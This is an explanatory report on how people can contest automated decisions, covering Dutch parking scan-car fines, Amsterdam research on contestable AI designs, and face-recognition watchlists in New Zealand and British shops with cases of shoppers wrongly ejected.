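If there are 600,000 objections and 500,000 wrongful fines a year, IamExpat's reading would mean that between 240,000 and 372,000 objections succeed, but the range would not cover drivers who don't object. DutchNews's reading would mean that between 200,000 and 310,000 wrongly fined drivers get their fine cancelled, and the other 190,000 to 300,000 are left with one they do not owe. DutchNews's version would be more useful because it would measure how well the objection procedure protects people.

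Success rates also differ a lot between cities. According to NOS, the public broadcaster, as reported by the magazine Linda, Utrecht and Rotterdam upheld 75% of objections, Amsterdam 66% and The Hague 37%. A high rate may mean that a city issues many bad fines, that the people who handle objections are generous, or that drivers object only when they have a strong case, so these figures are not a sound basis for ranking the cities' scan cars.

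### Nine fines and a wheel clamp

Drivers who find a paper ticket under the windscreen wiper can discover their mistake the same day. A fine from a scan car usually arrives days later, and by then the scan car may have passed again several times. One person reported a new number plate to the municipality, which failed to store it properly. As a result, the person received nine wrongful fines in a short time and a wheel clamp. The Amsterdam region's ombudsman said that once this "fining machine" starts up, hardly anybody can help.

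The delay is worse for people who get the fine only in the digital mailbox. NOS found that they were twice as likely to receive a reminder for not paying, and the National Ombudsman has asked municipalities to always send parking fines by post.

The letter is little help with an objection. In January 2025, none of the nine municipalities mentioned the scan car in it, and only one said the driver could see the photographs. A person fined in a town they have never visited would need both facts, because the photograph would probably show someone else's car.

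Drivers have to object to each fine separately. Seven of the nine municipalities required payment even while an objection was pending. Their known payment deadlines ranged from 14 to 30 days, compared with eight weeks for an ordinary traffic fine.

The 14-day minimum comes from a 1990 law on tax collection. The government first proposed ten days, which members of parliament thought was very short, even though they were told such bills would go mainly or only to businesses. The law's drafters were thinking of taxpayers who were already in default and could hardly have had in mind a driver whose plate a camera had misread.

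One of the large cities in the study may clamp a car with more than five unpaid fines. Six fines at €78.80 come to about €473, and the clamp costs another €158. If the owner does not pay everything within 24 hours, the city tows the car away for €461, which brings the total to nearly €1,100. The city does not allow payment in instalments.

Disabled drivers are particularly at risk because the remote reviewer may not see their paper card, the rules differ between municipalities, and a card can expire while its holder waits for the medical examination needed to renew it. The authority also worries about the roughly 2.5 million people in the Netherlands who have trouble reading and writing, many of whom also have limited digital skills. They are more likely to enter a number plate incorrectly in an app and to struggle with objecting to the fine. Heerma pointed out that anyone may object by letter,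 which doesn't require a computer, but people who find the parking app confusing may find a legal letter just as difficult.

### What municipalities have changed

Noordwijk, a seaside town, started using a scan car in 2024. In January 2025 local councillors complained of an enormous increase in fines and asked how many objections had gone to the parking company P1. Gemeente Noordwijk's reply, *schriftelijke vragen ig art 32 RvO inzake aantal bezwaarschriften P1* (2025), lists the upheld objections by category. NOS later reported that thousands of people were getting refunds for wrongful fines.

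A refund on this scale can in principle reach drivers who never objected, if the municipality looks for everyone affected by the same mistake. The national government has no plans for similar refunds. When asked about compensation, Heerma said that a wrongful fine is annulled on objection or appeal, and that the driver then gets back anything already paid. He also refused to reprimand municipalities. *(Onterechte) parkeerboetes door scanauto's zijn primair verantwoordelijkheid van gemeenten* (Gemeente.nu, 2026) reports that he considers parking enforcement their own responsibility, even where there are concerns about it.

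Five of the nine municipalities had what the authority calls a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically stops or flags repeated fines for the same car. One large city stops after three fines in two weeks and investigates. Another allows one fine every 24 hours in the same place but up to five a day in total, so a car that moves around could collect fifteen in three days. At €78.80 each, that is €1,182, compared with €236 under the first city's rule. Elsewhere, a third fine alerts a member of staff, who follows a set procedure. These rules are among the most promising changes because they can work before the driver knows of a problem.

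In 2025, a few municipalities also stopped demanding payment while an objection was pending. The ParkerenPlus system lets disabled cardholders register once for paid parking in every participating municipality. Its app can link a card to up to three number plates, so the lookup finds a right to park and no reviewer has to spot the card. According to the Minister van Langdurige Zorg, Jeugd en Sport (2026), who is responsible for disability policy, about thirty municipalities had introduced ParkerenPlus by June 2026. The app requires a government digital login, but a telephone helpline is also available. Most of these municipalities have kept ordinary disabled spaces where a card on the dashboard is enough.

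Fixing the causes has been slower. The authority found that some errors had recurred in the same form for years despite repeated objections. Outsourcing probably contributes. Six of the nine municipalities had contracted out both the parking checks and the handling of objections, sometimes to a single company, while remaining legally responsible for the result. The study's example of a contractor's reporting requirements includes the scan car's average speed, the scans per hour and the number of fines, but not upheld objections. Only one municipality had carried out both an internal and an external audit.

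Court rulings have not forced a change either. In 2018 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that the city's use of scan cars did not violate the right to private life. In a case reported in November 2026, a driver lost because their legal adviser had sent an objection to a Haarlem fine to the municipality of Almere. According to Gemeente.nu's *Bezwaar tegen parkeerboete bewust naar verkeerde gemeente gestuurd* (2026), the court thought this was probably a deliberate attempt to make the objection harder to handle.

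More places are adopting scan cars. Apeldoorn began using them in February 2026. Its entry in the national register, Municipality of Apeldoorn's *Scan car* (2026), is filed under "Other algorithms", although the data protection authority considers such systems "impactful" by the register's own definition. In Rotterdam, a trial that started in September 2025 uses scan cars to find vehicles parked on the pavement as well. Those cases go to the national fine collection agency as traffic offences, so the same scan car can now lead to two kinds of fine from two authorities.

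## Two Amsterdam designs, a charge point that explains itself and a camera car that can be disputed

By the time a Dutch driver can object to a scan car's fine, evidence of unloading, such as a fridge on the pavement, is gone. Researchers and designers in Amsterdam have looked for ways to build the chance to object into such systems from the start. They began with public charge points for electric cars, an easier case because the driver stands in front of the machine and risks losing little more than charging time.

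### Dividing power between two cars

Smart charging software controls when and how fast each plugged-in car charges. The local grid can't supply every car at full speed at once, and operators also want cars to charge when there is plenty of solar or wind power. Amsterdam's system, Flexpower, speeds up charging when solar energy is available and slows it down when demand on the grid peaks.

ElaadNL, a Dutch knowledge centre for electric car charging, gives the example of two people who plug in at the same time, when one needs the car that day and the other doesn't need it until the next. As an invented illustration, suppose that each car needs 24 kilowatt-hours (kWh), the first driver leaves at 9 p.m., and the grid can spare 10 kilowatts between 6 and 9 p.m. The software then has 30 kWh to divide between the two cars.

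| Rule | Car leaving at 9 p.m. | Car leaving tomorrow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 15 kWh | 15 kWh | The first driver leaves 9 kWh short |
| Most urgent first | 24 kWh | 6 kWh | The second car gets the rest by about 10:50 p.m. |
| Shared cars count double, and the second car is shared | 10 kWh | 20 kWh | The first driver leaves 14 kWh short |

Charging the most urgent car first works best here, but the software needs drivers' departure times, and drivers have a reason to exaggerate their hurry. Under the last rule, the first driver comes back to a car with less than half the charge it needed. The driver can't tell whether the cause is a faulty cable, a busy grid or a city policy that favours shared cars.

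The Transparent Charging Station was meant to solve this problem. ElaadNL, the grid operator Alliander and the design agency The Incredible Machine built it in 2017 as a physical prototype for demonstrations. Its display showed how much power was available and how the software divided it between the cars, using graphics borrowed from video games. ElaadNL argued that if people could see the factors used in the algorithm and the result, they could judge whether it was fair.

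The design won a Dutch Design Award in 2018. According to AMS Institute, an urban innovation centre in Amsterdam, a second version went into a test environment in Arnhem, and the partners planned to try it in a city.

### Nine drivers and a cardboard charge point

In 2019 ElaadNL and The Incredible Machine started a follow-up project with the city to design a display that would fit Amsterdam's existing charge points. Researchers from Delft University of Technology advised the designers, studied the project's documents and tested the result with nine drivers, two women and seven men, over two days at a fast-charging site.

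The prototype was a full-size cardboard copy of an Amsterdam charge point with a tablet on top. It had no control over the electricity, and a researcher changed the pictures on the tablet with a hidden remote control. The researchers told the drivers only that they were testing a "smart" charge point that adjusted its charging speed. The drivers thought aloud while they went through the steps of charging, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

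The tablet listed the rules that governed the charging speed, with the current state and effect of each. At the end it showed a receipt with the total energy, any changes to the rules while the driver was away, and a QR code for a digital copy. After the first five drivers, the team replaced amperes, which meant little to people, with kilowatts, and showed the longer explanations only when the driver tapped for them.

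The project's documents show that its partners hoped transparency would help the public accept smart charging. One called for a positive tone and "no algorithmic doom scenarios". But most of the drivers had no objection to smart charging in the first place. Many didn't much care how the software worked, because they were parked in the city anyway and saw a charge there as a bonus.

The drivers did mind the amount of information. "I just want to charge," one of them said. Using a charge point was already fiddly, and most of them started in the wrong order, swiping a card and plugging in the cable until something happened. One driver was interested in how the system worked but would have preferred to read about it afterwards.

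The drivers were generally indifferent, except to the priority for shared cars. Several disliked it, though some accepted the environmental reason for it. None of the nine drove a shared car. Some wanted to know who decided what counted as one, and an Amsterdam resident feared that politicians would take the policy further. The display worked very well here because it showed people a political choice they could disagree with.

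The drivers then had nowhere to take their disagreement. Many had mistaken the list of rules for a list of options and tried to choose from it. One of them, on realising that the system decided almost everything, asked what the information was for. When asked what they would do about a decision they disagreed with, most drivers said they would look for another charge point, one said they would complain on Twitter, and nobody suggested using the receipt.

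Nine people are too few to show how common these reactions are. They were also mostly well educated, and regular users might learn to ignore the parts of the display they didn't need. The main problem was in the design, and a larger sample would not have changed it. The display told drivers about a decision and the reasons for it, but did not connect them to anyone who could change it.

Kars Alfrink, one of the Delft researchers, had said in a documentary about the charging station that explanations should let drivers judge whether it was fair and see who was responsible. In TU Delft's *Contestable AI gives citizens more control over smart technology*, Alfrink asks, "What good is an explanation when you disagree with the AI?" Alfrink's doctoral thesis, *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, examines this question in charge points, camera cars and fraud-risk models.

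### Five features and six practices

The researchers first needed to know what a contestable system would contain. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) sorts proposals from 19 publications into five features of a system and six practices for the people who develop and run it. The framework is not specific to any technology, but applied to a scan car, the features might look like this:

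| Feature | What it involves | Example for a scan car |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Limits on what the system can do alone, such as a second, independent system that checks its decisions | Another company's software reads the same photograph, and a person checks any plate on which the two disagree |
| Interactive control | Staff, and sometimes the people affected, can correct or override an output or add missing facts | A driver enters "unloading until 10:20" before the city decides on a fine |
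| Explanations | People learn that there was a decision, how to contest it, how the operator reached it and why the operator thinks it is right | The letter includes the photographs and the reason why the reviewer ruled out unloading |
| Human review and intervention requests | People can put their case to somebody with the power to change the decision | The driver phones a member of staff who can cancel the fine during the call |
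| Tools for scrutiny | Outsiders can examine the system as a whole | The city publishes the share of fines that turn out to be wrong |

The framework requires a human reviewer to have the authority to change the decision and access to more information than the system provided. It also requires a real exchange of arguments, so a form that lets people describe their misfortune is not enough. The office staff who approve Dutch parking fines from photographs would not meet these conditions.

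Alfrink and colleagues also distinguish explanation from justification. "The register contained no payment for this plate" explains a fine. To justify it, the city would also have to say why it charges for parking at that place and time, and why it didn't treat the stop as unloading. A driver who accepts every fact in the explanation may still have a good argument against the justification.

The practices cover the whole life of a system, from the decision to build it onwards.

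| Practice | What it involves | Example for a scan car |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in advance | The operator assesses likely harms and makes contestability a condition of accepting the system | The city rejects any system that cannot show drivers their photographs |
| Agonistic development | Developers and affected people argue openly about how the system should represent them | Removal firms, disabled drivers and residents debate what should count as unloading |
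| Quality assurance during development | The developers test the system on varied data and get feedback before launch | They measure errors on dented and foreign plates separately |
| Quality assurance after deployment | The operator monitors results and learns from corrections and appeals | Ten cancelled fines in one street lead to an inspection there |
| Risk mitigation | Staff and the public learn what the system can and cannot do | Reviewers learn that a photograph cannot show whether the driver is carrying boxes upstairs |
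| Third-party oversight | Outside bodies inspect the system, including parts that must stay confidential | An auditor examines the supplier's software without publishing it |

"Agonistic" comes from a political theory that treats conflict as a normal and useful part of democracy. The people involved don't have to agree on every design choice, but they have to agree on a procedure for settling disputes. Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that careless designers could use this as an excuse to leave the public to find their mistakes. They would therefore require operators to account for the decisions that led to a dispute.

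Appeals can also put too much burden on individuals. The framework's remedies include letting others represent them and publishing appeal cases so that people with the same problem can find one another. A driver with nine fines from the same mistake, or nine drivers with one each, could then present the fines as a pattern.

The framework is a useful checklist, but many of the 19 publications proposed ideas that nobody had tested, and Alfrink and colleagues did not test the collection either. The framework also depends on a person having time to intervene, so they think it probably doesn't suit the shared control of self-driving cars, where a decision may take a fraction of a second.

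### A two-minute film about rubbish

To show what the framework might mean in a city, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Contestable Camera Cars*, made an animated film with a professional filmmaker. A camera car is any car that gathers data through cameras, including a parking scan car, but the one in the film looks for rubbish. The idea came from a real trial in Amsterdam. The film lasts one minute and 57 seconds and has four parts:

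1. **The service.** The car spots rubbish in the streets and sends the data away for processing. The system turns them into a heat map and decides which places to clean first. Trucks drive off, and a worker throws the rubbish into one of them.
2. **The risks.** People feel spied on and use public space less. The system mistakes other objects for rubbish, which leads to confrontations with the collectors. Its model also becomes outdated, so trucks go to the wrong places while rubbish piles up elsewhere.
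3. **The dispute.** The residents affected use explanations to understand what happened, then contact the city through a channel built into the system. They discuss the problem with a city representative, and the two sides decide what to do.
4. **The changes.** The city puts the car's purpose on its bodywork and deletes personal data before transmission. A person checks the images before collectors act on them, and developers regularly update the model with new data. The trucks then drive off again.

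The film covers more of the steps to a successful challenge than the charging display does, since the residents get a reply and the city fixes the cause as well as the individual mistake. It also makes the process look easy, because every complaint leads to an improvement and no one waits months for an answer or gets refused. The people who feel watched get a clearly labelled car that keeps less data, but the cameras are still there. Someone who thought the city should not film the streets at all would probably still object.

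Alfrink and colleagues meant the film to start a discussion, not to serve as a plan. Between May and September 2022 they showed it to 17 civil servants who worked with AI for the city of Amsterdam and interviewed them online, usually for 30 to 45 minutes. Ten worked in innovation and research, two in legal affairs and only two in traffic, public space and parking. The interviewees knew a lot about how the city develops technology, but the study did not include residents who had tried to dispute a decision.

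### What the civil servants thought would go wrong

The civil servants broadly sympathised with the idea, but Alfrink and colleagues identified 13 obstacles in their answers. Several concerned the residents, whom the film showed calmly presenting their case. Residents may not know that an algorithm was involved in a decision, and they usually see only how the decision affects them. Even staff can misunderstand the system. One interviewee said colleagues took a score of 0.8 to mean 80% accuracy, when it measured how well a model located objects in an image.

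The interviewees did not want a separate helpline for digital matters, because residents can't be expected to work out whether software caused their problem. They preferred the city's ordinary phone number, with staff passing each question to the right department. In practice, some development teams were answering residents' emails themselves, although interviewees thought this was the job of the departments that used the systems. The city also had no way to use residents' corrections to train its models. Staff could report faults through an internal system that residents could not use.

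The most serious objection was what the interviewees called "reporting inequality". Affluent neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish than disadvantaged ones, and so get better service than seems fair. The rubbish-detecting car was partly meant to correct this by scanning every street in the same way. If the city then adjusted the system whenever somebody complained, the neighbourhoods that complained most would regain their advantage. Residents who join consultations are also often the "usual suspects", although the city sometimes pays people to take part or goes to local festivals to find others.

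Some interviewees replied that a change prompted by one complaint is fine if it benefits most people. That seems right for a fault such as a misread letter, since correcting it helps everyone with a similar plate. The argument is less convincing when streets compete for the same trucks. A city could reduce the problem by treating complaints as clues and checking a random sample of streets, including some where nobody has complained.

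Other obstacles were political. Many interviewees thought elected councillors should debate whether to use an algorithm and how it would carry out policy, but the politicians responsible often lacked the knowledge to do so. When a new government changes policy after an election, nobody routinely updates the rules in the software. Outside watchdogs tend to act only after an incident, and some interviewees doubted that the watchdogs understood the technology.

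The existing procedures for complaints and appeals were slow, costly and dependent on paper letters. One interviewee said the city quickly treats a person who objects as a difficult citizen, when ten similar complaints ought to make officials ask whether something is wrong. The legal department phoned people who had started an appeal, to hear them out and look for another solution, but it also offered them the chance to withdraw. Such a call could spare people a stressful appeal, but it could also persuade someone with a good case to give up, so the city would need to record why people withdrew.

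Parking enforcement was one of the better examples because the city had an objections website and a free outside service would object on drivers' behalf. The website's photographs can also help the city. One interviewee described showing a court exactly what a scan car had recorded, after which the judge ruled in the city's favour.

The remaining obstacles were inside the organisation. A question about parking might go from a district office to the enforcement department and then to an officer in the street. A successful trial could take three to five years to become a normal service. Contracts with suppliers typically lasted three years, and if the city decided halfway through that it needed more transparency, it had to wait for the next tender. This may help explain why errors in outsourced parking enforcement can persist for years after drivers point them out.

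The city would also need more people who understood both the law and the software, better records of who had set each requirement, and enough staff to talk to residents. One interviewee compared this with freedom of information requests, which staff were two years behind on. Another thought the film depended on an assertive citizen and an official who "is willing to listen and has time for it". Without such an official, an appeals desk would add paperwork but do little to help residents.

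### Five loops between residents and the city

Alfrink and colleagues turned the interviews into a diagram. Its backbone is the ordinary route of democratic decisions: citizens elect policymakers, developers translate the policy into software, and the software helps to make decisions about citizens. Five loops give people ways to push back:

1. A person appeals against an individual decision.
2. Citizens take part in developing the system.
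3. Citizens take part in making the policy.
4. Developers look for patterns in all the appeals and correct the system.
5. Policymakers look for patterns in all the appeals and correct the policy.

The first loop might end in a refund for the driver with the fridge. If many cancelled fines involved unloading, developers could use the fourth loop to add a second check before a fine goes out. The appeals might also show that drivers and inspectors disagree about how long unloading may take. Policymakers would have to settle that through the fifth loop, because a software update can't.

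Alfrink and colleagues recommend all five loops but found that Amsterdam concentrated on individual appeals and participation in development. The fourth and fifth loops are particularly important because they can help people who never appealed. But both loops still start from appeals, so they could miss an error that mainly affects people who don't complain, which is the inequality the interviewees worried about.

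*Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) redraws the diagram as a large comic-style poster for designers. In this version, monitoring follows a more definite procedure. An archive collects the disputes, software searches it for patterns, and an alert goes to a human reviewer if certain conditions are met. The reviewer decides what to do, and a report goes to the policymakers and developers.

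They tried the poster out in five workshops with 18 professional designers, who had 33 to 55 minutes to redesign a real Amsterdam system. The system used a model to estimate the risk that a reported home was an illegal holiday rental, so that civil servants could decide which reports to investigate. The city never completed its trial of the model because of the pandemic and a change in the law.

The designers produced ten concepts. Some would notify residents as soon as the model had given them a risk score, before an inspector visited. One would provide an "open desk" where people could talk to a civil servant and perhaps correct the data, and would let residents see the inspector's checklist during the visit. Another would send everyone in the city an annual statement of the data held about them and their provisional score. This would solve the problem of noticing, but sending a fraud score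 to hundreds of thousands of innocent people might cause considerable alarm.

Seven of the ten concepts included some way to request human intervention, and seven had tools for outside scrutiny. Only two included monitoring of appeals for patterns, the part that corrects the cause of an error. Both did so only partially, although the diagram on the poster in front of the designers included it. The designers had less than an hour, which may explain the omission. A desk or a dashboard may also be easier to imagine than an archive that somebody has to read every month.

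### Giving parking enforcement some discretion back

A separate series of workshops, part of the Human Values for Smarter Cities project, also covered scan cars. In ThingsCon's *Generative Things* (2025), a collection of essays on responsible technology, Mike de Kreek and Tessa Steenkamp describe sessions at conferences in 2023 and 2024. Participants discussed a woman who parked an electric rental car to carry her holiday bags up to a fourth-floor flat. She knew unloading was free, and the rental car's plate was not in her parking app, so she did not pay.

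The city fined her and rejected her appeal. It said that unloading counts only if people "immediately" remove large or heavy items from the car, and that the inspection had found no unloading. She presumably thought she had unloaded immediately, since she took the bags straight upstairs. The city seems to have meant that she should have stayed within sight of the car. The process built around the scan car gave them hardly any opportunity to discuss this.

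Participants worried that such systems were making decisions more black and white, because somebody has to program every exception in advance. They also feared that people would lose the habit of settling small conflicts among themselves or with an official. The workshops generated ideas and didn't measure effects, so they can't show whether scan cars are doing this. Discretion isn't always fair either. An officer can excuse one driver and be harder on another, and a confident talker may do better than somebody who speaks little Dutch.

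One proposed redesign would notify the car's owner as soon as a scan car found no payment, so that the owner could explain before the city decided on a fine. Any dispute would then start while the evidence was still in the street. This would not have helped the woman with the holiday bags, because a rental company owned her car and her app did not contain the car's plate. Notifications would work best for people who already have the right plate in the right app, and those people are less likely to be fined wrongly.

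The other idea needs no app. A driver would leave a note under the windscreen wiper, such as "I am unloading", and the scan car would read it and come back about ten minutes later. The driver would be fined only if the parked car was still there. Anyone with a pen could use this, including someone in a rental car, and a dishonest note would gain the driver only about ten minutes. The fixed limit might still be too short for carrying a fridge up four flights of stairs, so some drivers would need another way to explain.

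De Kreek and Steenkamp report that municipalities often resist more discretion because people might lie or game the system. A city could measure how often that happens with the windscreen note by sending scan cars back on a randomly chosen half of its routes and comparing the fines with those on the other half. It would have to check a sample of uncontested fines as well as the objections, and look for cars that left within ten minutes but had not been unloading.

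Counting successful objections alone could make a good design look bad. Suppose that the ordinary routes produced 100 wrongful fines and drivers got 60 of them cancelled, while the routes with notes produced 30 and drivers got 15 cancelled. The number of successful objections would be three quarters lower on the routes with notes, and the share of wrongful fines cancelled would be 50% instead of 60%. But only 15 people would be left with a fine they did not owe, instead of 40.

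## Face recognition watchlists in shops

A shopper whose face triggers an alert usually gets no letter and learns of the decision only when a member of staff asks them to leave. A Dutch parking fine, by comparison, arrives in writing with a way to object.

### From the door to the aisle

Most of these systems work roughly like this:

1. After an incident, staff add a person to the watchlist with a picture, often a still from a security camera, and a short description of what happened.
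2. A camera at the entrance captures the face of everyone who comes in.
3. Software turns each face into a template, a set of numbers describing its geometry, and compares it with the templates on the watchlist.
4. If no score reaches the threshold, the system deletes the image, either at once or after a few days.
5. If a score does reach it, staff receive an alert on a phone.
6. Somebody compares the new picture with the stored one and decides whether they show the same person.
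7. Staff look for that person in the shop, then watch them, ask them to leave or call the police.

In the last step, an employee has to find the person in the shop without the software's help. By the time staff have checked the alert, the person may be several aisles away among dozens of other shoppers, and the employee has to recognise them from a small picture on a phone. The employee can therefore approach the wrong person even when the software correctly identified who came through the door.

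### 226 million scans in New Zealand

Some of the best figures come from New Zealand, where the supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island tried face recognition in 25 stores from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, had recommended a trial and monitored it. His office's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) gives the main counts, and the public broadcaster RNZ (2025) reported how many people staff had wrongly approached.

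| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned, including repeat scans of the same person | 225,972,004 |
| Alerts | 1,742 |
| Confirmed matches | 1,208 |
| People wrongly approached | 9 |
| People wrongly asked to leave | 2 |

The system produced one alert for about every 130,000 scans, or one every three days in each store. Staff should therefore usually have had time to check each alert properly.

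Staff did not confirm 534 of the alerts, or 31%. Some of the shoppers may have left before anyone could check, but if most of these alerts were false matches, the staff check prevented several hundred wrongful approaches. RNZ reported that all nine mistakes that got past the check were attributed to human error.

Foodstuffs had designed the safeguards with feedback from Webster's office. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, two trained members of staff had to verify each match. The watchlist was only for people who had engaged in seriously harmful behaviour, particularly violence, and staff could not add anyone under 18 or anyone they thought vulnerable. Stores did not share their lists. The system deleted images immediately if there was no match, and 99.999% of all scans were deleted within a minute. The remainder was about 2,300 images, not far above the number of alerts.

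During the trial, Foodstuffs also raised the threshold from 90% to 92.5%. The threshold is a similarity score, which measures how alike two pictures are. The chance that an alert is right also depends on how many strangers walk past the camera for each person on the list. Webster's office describes the threshold as the likelihood that the images match, which is easy to misread as the chance that they show the same person. If a score of 90% meant a 90% chance of that, no more than about one alert in ten should have failed the staff check, but three in ten did.

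Webster concluded that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. He considered the intrusion high, because the cameras captured every visitor's face, but thought the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. He also found the system effective at reducing harmful behaviour, especially serious violent incidents, though he advised some caution about the results.

This is a fairly strong argument for the cameras as Foodstuffs used them, since shop workers have a right not to be assaulted and the trial led to few known mistakes. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner limits its finding to the trial and calls the safeguards a key factor in it. A chain that lists people for stealing sandwiches and shares the list with neighbouring shops can't rely on that finding. Other retailers are following anyway. Defsec's *Bunnings to deploy facial recognition in New Zealand stores following Australian win*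 reports that Bunnings, a hardware chain, plans to start with two shops in Hamilton and then cover the country.

### Te Ani Solomon

One of the trial's stores was New World Westend in Rotorua. *Supermarket facial recognition trial* (Conchie, 2024) reported that staff there wrongly told Te Ani Solomon, a Māori mother, that she had been "trespassed", the New Zealand term for being banned from a property. The store called it a "genuine case of human error" and said it would apologise. Solomon said she felt racially discriminated against.

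Waatea News' *Facial recognition fails tech and ethics tests* (2024) adds that, by her account, during the encounter the staff were looking at a phone picture of a different Māori woman, who was wearing a cap. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori data ethicist, told Waatea News that the flaws of face recognition were well documented and that Foodstuffs had been irresponsible to try it in areas with many Māori and Pacific people.

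Webster could not be completely confident that the software treated Māori and Pacific people fairly, because it came from overseas and had not been trained on New Zealand's population. He therefore said shops must use it only with robust procedures, including human checks.

Solomon's case suggests that this answer may be too optimistic. Staff had the picture and still told the wrong woman she was banned. Their task is also harder than it looks, because a false match is by definition someone who resembles the person on the list. If both the software and the staff confuse Māori women with one another more often than they confuse other shoppers, the staff check will be least reliable for the shoppers the software most often misidentifies. Nine mistakes are too few to show whether this happened. Webster expects Foodstuffs to monitor how skin tone affects both the system's accuracy and the way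 stores respond to it, which is the right thing to measure.

Solomon took a claim to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, arguing that the technology was discriminatory. In December 2024 she said she would continue with the claim, according to RNZ's *Woman wrongly kicked out over Foodstuffs facial recognition fail* (2024). Foodstuffs said at the time that it would keep using face recognition. The tribunal does not appear to have published a ruling since.

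### How a face gets onto Facewatch's list

In Britain, Facewatch supplies many of the chains. Its customers include B&M, Home Bargains, Sports Direct, Farmfoods and Spar, according to Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026). Sainsbury's is installing the system in more of its supermarkets.

Theft and violence against staff are a real problem for retailers. *How data protection law can help protect businesses from crime* (2026), a post by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), cites an industry estimate of almost 5.5 million thefts and 43,000 violent incidents against staff a year.

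SmarterArticles' blog post *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes how the watchlist works. Much of the detail comes from a complaint that lawyers drafted for the campaign group Big Brother Watch in 2022, so some of it may be out of date. Police forces can add people, but most entries come from shop staff, who could report incidents from the previous two years. An entry holds a photograph, the date, a short summary and a name if the shop knows it. A person can be listed without a conviction, a charge or even a police report.

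GB News reports that Facewatch moderators review the security footage and witness accounts shops send in before flagging anyone to participating stores. When a face later matches someone on the watchlist, two algorithms and a human reviewer check the match, and Sainsbury's says a trained manager must also review it.

| | New Zealand trial | Facewatch |
|---|---|---|
| Who is on the list | People who did something seriously harmful | People reasonably suspected of crime or disorder |
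| Who shares it | Nobody outside the store | Other customers within 8 miles in London and up to 46 miles in the countryside (2022) |
| Images of other shoppers | Deleted immediately | Kept for five days (2022) |
| Who checks a match | Two trained members of staff | A reviewer at Facewatch, then shop staff |

Facewatch has more layers of checking, but sharing entries between shops means that any mistake they miss can do more harm. A false entry from one shop can reach chains the person has never visited, whose staff have only a picture and a line of text about the incident. Sharing over a wider area probably also makes each shop's list longer, and so leads to more false matches.

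### Three ways to stop an innocent person

The three possible mistakes look the same to the shopper, who is told to leave for something they did not do. Somebody with access to the system could find out which mistake occurred by asking three questions in order and stopping at the first "no".

| Question | If the answer is no | What needs correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Does the picture taken at the door show this shopper? | Staff approached the wrong person | The way staff find people in the shop |
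| Does the watchlist picture show this shopper? | The system made a false match | The threshold, the stored picture or the check |
| Did this shopper do what the entry describes? | The watchlist entry is wrong | The entry, in every shop that receives it |

**Warren Rajah.** Early in 2026, staff surrounded Rajah, a 42-year-old technology worker, in an aisle of a Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle, south London. A manager kept looking from a phone to his face, then nodded to her colleagues. *Sainsbury’s apologises after kicking innocent man out of supermarket* reports the company's statement that the technology had worked and that staff had approached the wrong person. Facewatch said that Rajah was not in its database and that no alert had concerned him. The alert was about somebody else, and the manager, whose comparison of phone and face was meant to be the safeguard, wrongly confirmed him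 as the match.

On 6 August 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's in East Dulwich stopped **Matt Arnold**, a comedy promoter, at a self-checkout, although he had scanned his shopping and his loyalty card. According to Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026), Sainsbury's said that its employees had mishandled a valid alert. This seems to be the same mistake that Sainsbury's staff made with Rajah about six months earlier.

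In April 2026, managers at a Sports Direct in Woolwich accused Anamaria Mihai of being a thief. Face recognition software had matched her to a watchlist entry about a theft of shoes in 2025, according to Big Brother Watch's *Sports Direct facial recognition error wrongly flags innocent woman as a thief* (2026). The published facts do not show whether the stored picture was of another woman, which would make it a false match, or of Mihai, which would mean somebody had attached the theft to the wrong customer. The two mistakes need different remedies, and Mihai could not tell which had happened without seeing the picture.

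In April 2025, a B&M shop in Cardiff told Byron Long, 66, that he was barred for stealing £75 worth of goods three weeks earlier. He had in fact bought a £7 packet of cat treats, and the shop's cameras had recorded it. Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition* rules out a false match. The system apparently recognised the right man, so a more accurate algorithm would not have prevented the false accusation.

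A clear false match is hard to find among the British cases. One possible case is that of a woman known as Sara, whom staff at a Home Bargains in Manchester threw out in 2024, less than a minute after she came in. They searched her bag, and she was banned from every shop that used the system. Facewatch later wrote to her and acknowledged an error, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Woman Mistaken As Shoplifter By Facewatch*, but her account would also fit a wrong entry on the watchlist. The software may seldom confuse people, but only Facewatch and the shop can see both the watchlist picture and the picture it was matched to, so the public usually has to learn from them what kind of mistake they made.

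Some wrong entries may also be deliberate. Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026) reports a former security guard's allegation that shops had put innocent people on watchlists for malicious reasons. This is one person's allegation, but shops do have the opportunity, because Facewatch's moderators depend heavily on what the shop chooses to send them.

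### Clearing one's name

Sainsbury's staff in Elephant and Castle took Rajah's shopping away, pointed to a sign about Facewatch and told him to email the company, which he had never heard of. To find out whether he was on the watchlist, he had to make a subject access request, a legal demand for a copy of one's data. *Sainsbury's wrongly ejects shopper over facial recognition error* (Eastern Eye) reports that he sent Facewatch a photograph and a copy of his passport. Facewatch replied that he was not on the list and referred him back to Sainsbury's. *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that the supermarket apologised and offered him a £75 voucher.

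Arnold's case was resolved faster. Staff also sent him to Facewatch, but the company confirmed the next day that the store had been wrong to remove him. He received an apology and a £150 voucher. Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected* reports that the East Dulwich store also paused its use of the system. No shop in the other British cases here publicly changed anything about the system itself.

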